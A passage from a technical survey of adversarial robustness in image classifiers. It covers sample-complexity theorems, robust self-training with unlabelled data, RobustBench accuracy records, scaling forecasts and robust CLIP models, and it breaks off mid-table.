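Even if photographs are perfectly separated, a developer still has to find the robust classifier from a limited number of examples. Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite datasets, but the number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. With a smooth boundary, ten dimensions and an epsilon of 0.1, that number is about 10²⁰, ignoring constant factors. They prove only that this many examples are enough, so fewer might also be enough.

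Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that the number of examples can be a real obstacle. Their theorem, "No Free Robustness", states that for a training set of any size there is a family of two-class tasks such that:

- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method finds a classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every task.
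- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family, barely better than guessing.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input in the proof's construction has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations. Each task uses a fixed rule to label every combination, and the family contains one task for every possible rule. The last feature reveals the label on a tiny scale, for example +0.001 for a positive label and −0.001 for a negative one.

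A learner that always uses the sign of the last feature is right every time and needs no training data. There is also a robust classifier, which rounds each of the first 22 features back to +1 or −1, undoing any attack smaller than 1, and then looks up the label in the rule.

But the learner doesn't know the rule. An attacker can set the last feature to zero with a change of only 0.001, and the learner must then predict the label from the other 22 features. Its 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the possible combinations of those features. It can be right on all of these, but for any other combination the rule is equally likely to give either label, so on average the learner is right on half of the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.2% plus half of 98.8%, or 50.6%.

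Every task in this family is r-separated, because two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the large features. Yang and colleagues' proof therefore applies to all of them, and robustness doesn't inherently require any loss of accuracy. But avoiding the loss entirely requires training on most of the combinations of feature values, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations.

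The theorem describes an average over all possible rules, almost all of which have no pattern. Photographs have patterns, so a learner with suitable assumptions could do much better on them. The gap between ordinary and robust learning is also much smaller on other separated tasks. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a straight boundary can separate. The number of examples needed for robust learning can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary learning does not grow.

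### How closely CIFAR-10 resembles the theorem

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 also has faint features that predict the label and strong ones that are hard to learn from. They ranked the 3,072 directions in which the images vary, from the strongest variation to the weakest, and trained networks on images that kept only some of these directions. They limited the total distance an attacker could move an image to 36/255, rather than limiting the change to each colour value, so their robust accuracy figures are not comparable with those above.

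| Directions kept | Share of variation | Standard accuracy, test | Certified robust accuracy, training | Certified robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The 2,560 directions in which the images vary least contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network classified 85% of test images correctly from them alone. A robust network could not use them even on its training images, because an attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals. From the 16 directions with the most variation, a robust network could fit most of its training images but generalized poorly to new ones. The gap between the two networks is smaller on full images, because the directions in between help a robust network considerably.

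Network design was not the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert built a network that reached 93.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. When they changed only the loss, the same design reached 61.7% certified robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy fell to 76.8%.

The amount of data mattered more, with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adding about five points of certified robust accuracy. At that rate, going from 62% to 95% would take about seven doublings, or about six million images, and probably more because the gains shrink at high accuracy. That is a lot of data, but far less than the worst case in the theory. Prach and Lampert estimate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images to be robust.

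### How large a robust model has to be

A robust classifier may also need a larger network. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how many parameters a network needs to fit any N training points, along with everything within a given radius of each point. The number depends on the ratio of that radius to half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. When the ratio is tiny, robustness needs essentially no extra parameters, but the number needed grows as the ratio does.

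For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' guarantee that robustness requires no extra parameters holds only for ratios below about one in 14 million. Yang and colleagues' measurements give a ratio of about 0.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues mainly use total distance and their results describe the hardest possible datasets.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, relate model size to stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. They prove that a classifier that fits n training points with only about n parameters must be unstable. High stability needs on the order of n × d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million. If the images really vary in far fewer ways than their 3,072 colour values allow,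 the smaller number counts instead. Prach and Lampert's rough estimate of 28 dimensions would reduce the requirement to 1.4 million parameters, which many image models already exceed.

The proof also assumes that even the best classifier of the chosen type makes some errors on new data, for example because some labels are wrong. It therefore does not apply where a perfect classifier is available, as in Yang and colleagues' argument. In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose as the networks became wider and then levelled off. However, their simplest CIFAR-10 networks had a standard accuracy of only about 50%, and the average distance to the boundary can be high even when many images lie close to it.

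Fitting the training images robustly is also much easier than being robust on new ones. According to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to N × d is enough to robustly fit N training images of dimension d. The number needed for a low robust error on new inputs can grow exponentially with d, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. If it does grow this fast, more training examples would not help a network of practical size, but nobody has shown that it does for photographs.

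## Unlabelled data and the accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, because there may be too little training data to find it. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for linear regression in 2020. They argued that image classification is similar, since people can recognise adversarially altered images and neural networks can fit them in training.

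The result is surprising because adversarial training only adds correctly labelled examples, which should rule out some wrong models and keep the right one. A regression with three features is enough to show how adding correct examples can make a model less accurate.

### A correct example that increases the error

A linear regression model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is the first feature plus the third, and the second is irrelevant. The features are uncorrelated and average zero. The second varies much more than the first, with a variance of 10 compared with 1.

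The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Large networks can also fit their training data in many ways, and this rule represents whatever determines which fit their training produces.

The ordinary fit, (0, 0, 1), is off by 1 in the first weight and correct in the others. The average squared error on new inputs is the sum over features of each feature's variance times the squared error in its weight. Here that is 1 × 1² = 1.

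Now we add an altered version of the training input, (1, 1, 0). The change is large, but it counts as a fair perturbation because the correct output is still 1. The ordinary model wrongly outputs 0 for it. For the model to output 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 each. The new fit is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is correct on both inputs. But its error on new inputs is 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75, almost three times the ordinary model's error.

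The altered example determines only the sum of the two weights. The training method splits that sum equally, which puts weight on the second feature when it should have none. The weights still moved closer to the true ones overall, with the sum of squared differences falling from 1 to 0.5. But part of the remaining difference is now in the second feature, where it adds more to the error because that feature varies more. If both features had a variance of 1, the error would have halved. The altered example increases the error here only if the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

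More data reverses the effect. Suppose we add a second training example, the input (0, 1, 0) with output 0. The ordinary fit is still (0, 0, 1), with an error of 1. Adding the same altered example now leaves the true weights as the only possible fit, so the error falls to zero.

### When extra examples are safe

Raghunathan and colleagues' first theorem gives the change in error for any set of extra examples:

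error of the ordinary fit − error of the fit with extra examples = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together. The vector v is the part of the ordinary fit's missing weights that the extra examples supply, and w is the part still missing. The first term, the benefit of the extra examples, is never negative. The second can be negative, and if it outweighs the first, the extra examples do harm. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which add up to −1.75, or 1 − 2.75.

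Any one of three conditions guarantees that the extra examples do no harm:

- The features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
- The training examples and extra examples together determine every weight.
- There is a single extra example, and it lies along one of the main directions in which the inputs vary (an eigenvector of Σ). The input (1, 0, 0) would qualify here.

A large increase in error also requires the true weights to be considerably larger than those of the ordinary fit, which means the true relationship is more complex than the data suggest. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this with a staircase. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, and nearly all inputs are already whole numbers. Given a few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is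 right for nearly every input. Robust training must also keep the output constant just around each example, so it fits a staircase that predicts badly for steps it has not seen. The robust fit had a larger error than the ordinary fit with 40 examples, but a smaller one with 25,000, which covered every step.

### Robust self-training

The robust fit in the staircase problem needs to see more inputs, but it doesn't need anyone to label them, since the straight line already gives the right output for most. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had proposed a training method that uses unlabelled inputs in this way, called robust self-training:

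1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use that model to label the unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model on both sets together, penalising wrong answers on the original inputs as well as answers that change under attack.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proposed a similar method.

In a task that Schmidt and colleagues studied in 2018, a robust model needs far more examples than an ordinary one. Carmon and colleagues, who wanted to raise robust accuracy, proved that the additional examples need no labels. Given enough unlabelled inputs, an ordinary classifier that is wrong up to a third of the time gives pseudo-labels good enough to reach a robust accuracy of 99.9%.

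Such poor labels are enough because the final classifier is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, +1 or −1. In this average, the pattern separating the classes adds up while random variation cancels out. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they cancel the contribution of another third, and the pattern keeps a third of its strength. The random variation shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so with enough inputs the average still points in the right direction.

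Raghunathan and colleagues asked how robust self-training affects standard accuracy. In the regression example, the altered input differs from the original by (1, 1, −1). Suppose an attacker can make this change to any input. A robust model's output must not change, so its first two weights must add up to its third, which the training example sets at 1. This is the same condition as before, but among the weights that meet it, robust self-training chooses those that keep the model's outputs on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the ordinary model's, rather than the smallest weights.

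The ordinary model gives no weight to the first two features, so the average squared difference from its outputs is the first weight squared plus ten times the second weight squared. A given weight adds ten times as much to this difference on the second feature as on the first, so the method gives the second feature a tenth as much weight. The weights are 10/11 and 1/11.

| Fit | Weights | Error from feature 1 | Error from feature 2 | Total error |
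|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the altered example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The unlabelled inputs helped by showing how much each feature varies. The pseudo-labels were often wrong, because the ordinary model that produced them ignores a feature that matters. The final model is still far better than the ordinary one.

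Raghunathan and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for linear regression under certain assumptions, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. Its robust error also equals its standard error.

Among all the weights that fit the labelled data and whose outputs the attack doesn't change, robust self-training picks those closest to the ordinary model's, measuring distance by how much the outputs differ. The true weights also meet both conditions, so by Pythagoras' theorem the ordinary model's error equals the squared distance between the two models plus the new model's error. In the example these are 10/11 and 1/11, which add up to 1. Since neither part can be negative, the new model's error cannot exceed the ordinary model's.

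The proof assumes that the training outputs are noise-free, that unlabelled inputs are unlimited, and that no allowed attack changes the correct output. If the outputs were noisy, the true weights might not fit the training data exactly, and the geometric argument would fail. The theorem also covers only squared error in a linear model, so it does not guarantee anything about a neural network's accuracy in classifying photographs.

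### Results with 500,000 unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Most pictures in that collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the team trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh, "none of these". For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 pictures the classifier was most confident about. They removed near-copies of the test images beforehand. Many of the selected "frogs" and "deer" were something else. The model that supplied the pseudo-labels had a standard accuracy of 96.0%.

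Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 images to measure the effect on both kinds of accuracy, with a perturbation size of 8/255. They combined self-training with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, the method with an adjustable weight on robustness.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
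| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Stable answers only, no pseudo-labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial with self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES with self-training | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training removed more than half of the accuracy loss from adversarial training, cutting it from 7.9 points to 3.4, while robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points. The pseudo-labels were essential to this reduction. A model that used the unlabelled images only to make its answers more stable had a standard accuracy of 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without any extra images.

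The 3.4-point gap is between a robust model trained with the extra images and an ordinary model trained without them. Ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% accuracy, which widens the gap to 4.6 points. Carmon and colleagues note that ordinary training of the same network design can reach 97.4% with stronger data augmentation, which widens it to 5.6 points. They tried the same kind of augmentation in robust training, but it did not help.

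The network also falls well short of the theorem's other conclusion, that robust error equals standard error in the regression. The best standard accuracy with robust self-training was 91.8%, but that network's robust accuracy was 33 points lower. The attack still changed many of its predictions on new images, while the theorem requires them to stay the same.

Carmon and colleagues also measured certified robust accuracy, which does not depend on the strength of any particular attack. At a perturbation size of 2/255, adding the unlabelled images raised certified robust accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The improvement is therefore not an artefact of weak attacks, though it is smaller than in the main test.

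### Smaller perturbations and larger training sets

With weaker attacks, the loss of accuracy seems to disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 at two lower perturbation sizes. The ordinary version had a standard accuracy of 94.63%.

| Perturbation size | Standard accuracy, adversarial | Standard accuracy, with self-training | Robust accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, with self-training |
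|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% | 95.58% | 85.59% | 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 92.69% | 95.15% | 77.87% | 83.50% |

The robust models with self-training were 0.95 and 0.52 points more accurate than the ordinary one. But the ordinary model was again trained without unlabelled images. In the main test, those images raised an ordinary network's accuracy by 1.2 points, and a gain of that size would cancel both leads.

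Some kinds of robustness don't reduce accuracy, even without unlabelled data. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it slightly, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training with unlabelled data raised it to 95.8%.

If limited data causes the loss of accuracy, a larger labelled training set should also reduce it. In a 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of images grew. They extrapolated that enough data should close the gap, though their experiment used perturbations of at most 4/255, half the usual size. The gains from self-training were about three times as large when labelled data were scarce as they were on the bigger training sets.

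Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping on small datasets and hurting on large ones. In the 2019 experiment, adversarial training was also slightly better than ordinary training when there were only about 100 images. Both trends may therefore be real, with the cost appearing as the dataset grows and shrinking as it grows further. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens for weak attackers in their simplified setting. On MNIST, the 2019 paper attributes the loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured to incomplete training. With different starting values for the parameters, adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy.

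More data does not always help, however. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied a simple classifier on two normally distributed classes. Against a weak attacker, more data made the robust model more accurate on unaltered inputs. Against a medium attacker, more data made it less accurate at one stage, and against a strong attacker, more data reduced its accuracy almost from the start. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the strong attacker can change an input's correct label, a possibility their own analysis rules out. Their explanation therefore applies to photographs only if the usual perturbations leave the correct label unchanged.

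### How many extra images, and how good their labels must be

Correct labels for the extra images make little difference. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, the house-number collection, which comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. They trained the same network design without the extra images, with the images and their labels, and with the images but not their labels, all at a perturbation size of 4/255.

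| Training data | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Replacing pseudo-labels with true labels raised both of the robust model's scores by only 0.4 points. With pseudo-labels, the gap in standard accuracy between the ordinary and robust models fell from 1.9 points to zero, partly because pseudo-labels limited the ordinary model, which gained another 1.1 points from true labels. When all the labels were true, the robust model was still 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

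On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues found that 8,000 labelled images were enough for robust self-training to match the robust accuracy of earlier methods that used all 50,000 labels. But the classifier that selected the unlabelled images had seen all the labels, so the number of labels needed is somewhat higher. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) found a negligible difference between true labels and pseudo-labels on these images.

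The choice of images matters more. When Carmon and colleagues replaced half of their selected images with random ones from the same source, robust accuracy still improved noticeably. When they used only random images, the gain was negligible.

It is still unclear whether more images would remove the rest of the cost. The first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain in robust accuracy of the full 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. Carmon and colleagues caution against reading much into this trend, because they did not tune the training separately for each amount of data, and larger networks or longer training might make better use of more images. They also had few suitable images left. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeated the selection and found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 images still raised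 robust accuracy by 1.83 points. However, the more images it selected, the less likely they were to show any of the ten classes. Later researchers addressed this shortage by training on artificially generated images.

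## How large the accuracy cost of robust image models is in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the main public ranking has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, up from 87.14% for the leading model of 2018. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. Its standard accuracy is still between one and six points lower than an ordinary model's, depending on which ordinary model we compare it with.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

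RobustBench ranks image models by their robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow the slope of the model's loss, one searches for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes, and one uses only the model's outputs. A model gets credit for an image only if it still classifies it correctly under all four. Developers can't make a model look robust by choosing weak settings, because the attacks have none to adjust. If a more specialised attack lowers a model's score, RobustBench also lists the lower score.

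The table shows each new record at a perturbation size of 8/255, using those lower figures. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design for image models. The two numbers give a network's depth in layers and its width.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
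| 2020 | 70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 70-16, modified | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

For comparison, RobustBench lists an ordinary 28-10 network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

A method called MeanSparse briefly appeared to hold the record, scoring 75.28% against AutoAttack. It takes a trained robust model and adds a component that blocks small variations in the network's internal signals. An attack designed to get around this component cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 2024 model in the table.

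In April 2026 the ranking still had no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. This may be because the ranking is inactive. Nobody updated its code between the end of March and the end of August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that after adversarial training, a network's outputs changed less on images where an attack succeeded than on images where it failed. The attack still succeeded because the decision boundary lay too close to those images. Their method therefore trains the outputs to change gradually between the original image and the altered one. They report higher standard and robust accuracy than earlier robust methods on small and medium-sized networks, but still describe the trade-off between the two as inherent to adversarial training.

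### Larger networks and generated images

Larger networks helped mainly when there was enough data to train them. In 2020, one research team trained networks of two sizes with additional photographs, and the larger (70-16) beat the smaller (28-10) by 1.6 points of standard accuracy and 3.1 points of robust accuracy. Without the additional photographs, the team's 70-16 network reached 85.29% standard accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, almost the same as its much smaller 34-20 network.

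The 2019 to 2021 records relied on unlabelled photographs, as in robust self-training. Later records used pictures from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. A diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set can produce as many new pictures as a developer wants, and RobustBench does not count these as extra data.

The quality of the generated pictures matters as well as their number. A 70-16 network trained on 100 million of them in 2021 had a standard accuracy of 88.74% and a robust accuracy of 66.10%. Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used half as many pictures from a better generator and reached 93.25% and 70.69% with the same network design. Its smaller 28-10 network, trained on 20 million pictures, also beat the 2021 record on both scores.

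*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes the CIFAR-10 records to additional training images and the best ImageNet results to larger models. Bunzel calculated that the mean standard accuracy of the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust of these models has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and withstands AutoAttack on 62.12% of images with perturbations of up to 4/255. It uses MeanSparse, so a more specialised attack might lower its robust accuracy.

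### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

A developer can also recover accuracy by running two networks together. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, averages the class probabilities from an ordinary network and a robust one. Robust networks tend to give correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones, even under attack, and MixedNUTS increases this difference with a fixed formula before averaging.

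Suppose the combined score gives the robust network 60% of the weight and the ordinary network 40%. An attacker alters a frog photograph so that the ordinary network gives "truck" 100%, while the robust network still gives "frog" 90%. The combined score is 54% for "frog" and at most 46% for "truck", so the answer is still correct. On an unaltered frog photograph, the robust network might give "truck" 45% and "frog" 40%. If the ordinary network gives "frog" 100%, the combined score is 64% for "frog" and 27% for "truck", which corrects the robust network's mistake.

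On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust model with a standard one, has a standard accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its robust model resembles the best robust 70-16 networks trained on 50 million generated images, which reach about 93.3% and 71%. Combining the models therefore raises standard accuracy by almost two points and lowers robust accuracy by about one.

The gain is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. According to RobustBench, the most robust single network there scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack, while MixedNUTS scores 83.08% and 41.80%. Nearly eight points of the single network's accuracy loss were therefore avoidable at almost the same robustness. MixedNUTS needs no further training, but it has to run two networks on every image.

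MixedNUTS is also slightly more accurate than the ordinary 28-layer network that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10. Making it robust may still have lowered its accuracy, because the ordinary network inside MixedNUTS has 152 layers and could well be more accurate on its own.

### The limits that scaling experiments predicted

The team behind the 2024 record also tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could take robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They produced the images at seven levels of quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which is:

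loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other values come from the fit. Making the network larger shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither affects E. Lower-quality images increase both B and E. The formula predicted the results for two sets of images left out of the fit.

According to the formula, network size (N) and dataset size (D) should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. The previous record-holder was too large for its dataset by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computing, they reached the record of 73.71%. Another network, trained without any real photographs, still reached 93.27% standard accuracy and 71.7%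 robust accuracy.

However, the formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Just reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times the computing used to set the record, and it would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

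These forecasts assume the training methods and networks of 2024. They extend a curve far beyond the data it was fitted to, and a better method would have a different curve. So the 90% plateau is not a limit on every possible classifier, unlike the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for an artificial task.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could do better than 90%. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team classified those altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

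The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images showed nothing clearly recognisable.

The limit of 8/255 is therefore too large to preserve the true label of every image. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer to people, the test still counts "deer" as an error. A model could get a perfect score only by giving some images labels that no longer fit them, so part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from a flaw in the test.

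Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for a little over a quarter of the model's errors under attack, and without them the model is still 17 points less accurate than people.

The study was small, and the people did worse than usual on the unaltered versions of these images, so some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. The attack also targeted the network, and people might make more mistakes if an attacker could target them directly.

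The invalid images also complicate Yang and colleagues' argument that image classes lie too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another. People sometimes see a different animal after a change within the usual perturbation limit. If the altered image could also occur as a real photograph of that other animal, the classes overlap at this limit, and no classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

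Invalid images might lower standard accuracy too. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks also create these images during adversarial training. A network that learns to call a deer-like picture "horse" may make mistakes on real deer.

### The average loss across 186 models

Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, compares the standard accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for several choices of ordinary model. The second row covers a weaker attack, which can move an image a total distance of at most 0.5.

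| Test | Robust models | Same or similar design | Same design only | Median ordinary model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models is roughly twice as large when the robust model is compared with the best ordinary model instead of one with the same design. Most of that difference comes from the newer designs and additional training data of the best ordinary models.

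Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same design for only 90 of the robust models and used a similar design for another 94. For the 70-16 network, which holds several of the best CIFAR-10 results, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a smaller 40-8 network. But a 28-10 network, also smaller than the 70-16, has a published accuracy of 96.00%, so the comparison probably understates the loss for the best robust models. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the models matched only to a similar design reduces the average loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only ten models remain.

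Bunzel counts two robust models that are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. One leads an approximate match by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the weaker attack. The other leads by 0.39 points on ImageNet, where all the matches are exact, but better training might explain that lead. The ordinary ImageNet accuracies come from the original training recipes, and improved versions of many of those networks exist. Bunzel also mentions a third model that is 0.17 points ahead of an approximate match.

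The averages include models going back to 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy robust models now lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The ten are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, about half the average loss for all 98. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are still 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and on ImageNet the gap is 13 points.

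### Robust vision-language models

Recent work on vision-language models, which connect images with text, reports that both kinds of accuracy can improve together. Much of it starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the description that fits it best, such as "a photo of a frog", without training on the specific classes.

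Researchers made earlier robust versions of CLIP, including TeCoA and FARE, by briefly training the finished model further on attacked ImageNet pictures. This damaged its performance on other kinds of images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial training from the beginning, on about a billion captioned images. The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with the others on ImageNet. The TeCoA and FARE versions shown were trained against perturbations of 4/255, the same size as in the test.

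| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP is about as accurate as TeCoA and much more robust, and it is both more accurate and more robust than FARE. Its accuracy is within two points of ordinary CLIP's, but ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on more data, so an ordinary model of the same size with as much training data might be further ahead.

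The results on other image collections show how much the training data matters. On photographs of cars, ΔCLIP scores 91.7% and ordinary CLIP 79.4%. But OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on a different public collection, scores 89.6%, so most of ΔCLIP's lead over CLIP is probably unrelated to robustness. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, ΔCLIP is 31 points behind ordinary CLIP but level with OpenCLIP. On satellite images, it trails both by more than 20 points.

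A trade-off reappeared in visual assistants built on ΔCLIP to answer questions about images. On one set of questions, adding strong adversarial training to the assistant's own training raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.8% to 69.5%. This comparison is fairer than the one with ordinary CLIP because the assistants with and without this added training started from the same image model.

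Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, studied which parts of a model make it robust. They replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one after another with those of FARE, a robust version of CLIP. On one image collection, replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy from zero to 55.0%. Replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%, close to the maximum. The deeper layers added little robustness, and on collections unlike ImageNet they reduced both robust and standard accuracy.

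Their method, R-Adapt, therefore leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It slightly blurs each image to remove fine detail, then mixes a fixed pattern into the output of the first attention component. In the best version, the team learned this pattern from 2,000 attacked images. Standard accuracy averages 67.0% over 16 image collections, compared with 56.2% for FARE and 69.8% for ordinary CLIP. Because the weights are identical, the 2.8-point loss against ordinary CLIP is one of the cleanest measurements available. The loss varies a lot between collections. In a test of the method's components, accuracy fell by about one point on everyday objects and by ten points on photographs of food.

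The gain in robustness is less certain. Nie and colleagues report robust accuracies of 57.2% for R-Adapt and 52.8% for FARE at 4/255, but another attack in the same paper reduces R-Adapt to 53.5%, which removes most of its lead over FARE. In their tests FARE loses only a few points under attack, whereas in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test it loses half its accuracy, so the robust accuracies in the two papers are not comparable. An attack designed for R-Adapt could lower its score further, as happened to MeanSparse.

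### How much of the cost has gone

Between 2018 and 2024, the standard accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model rose by 6.5 points, and its robust accuracy rose too. At least that much of the original accuracy loss was therefore removable. The share of the loss this represents depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison.

| Ordinary model | Its standard accuracy | Loss in 2018 | Loss in 2024 | Share removed |
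|---|---|---|---|---|
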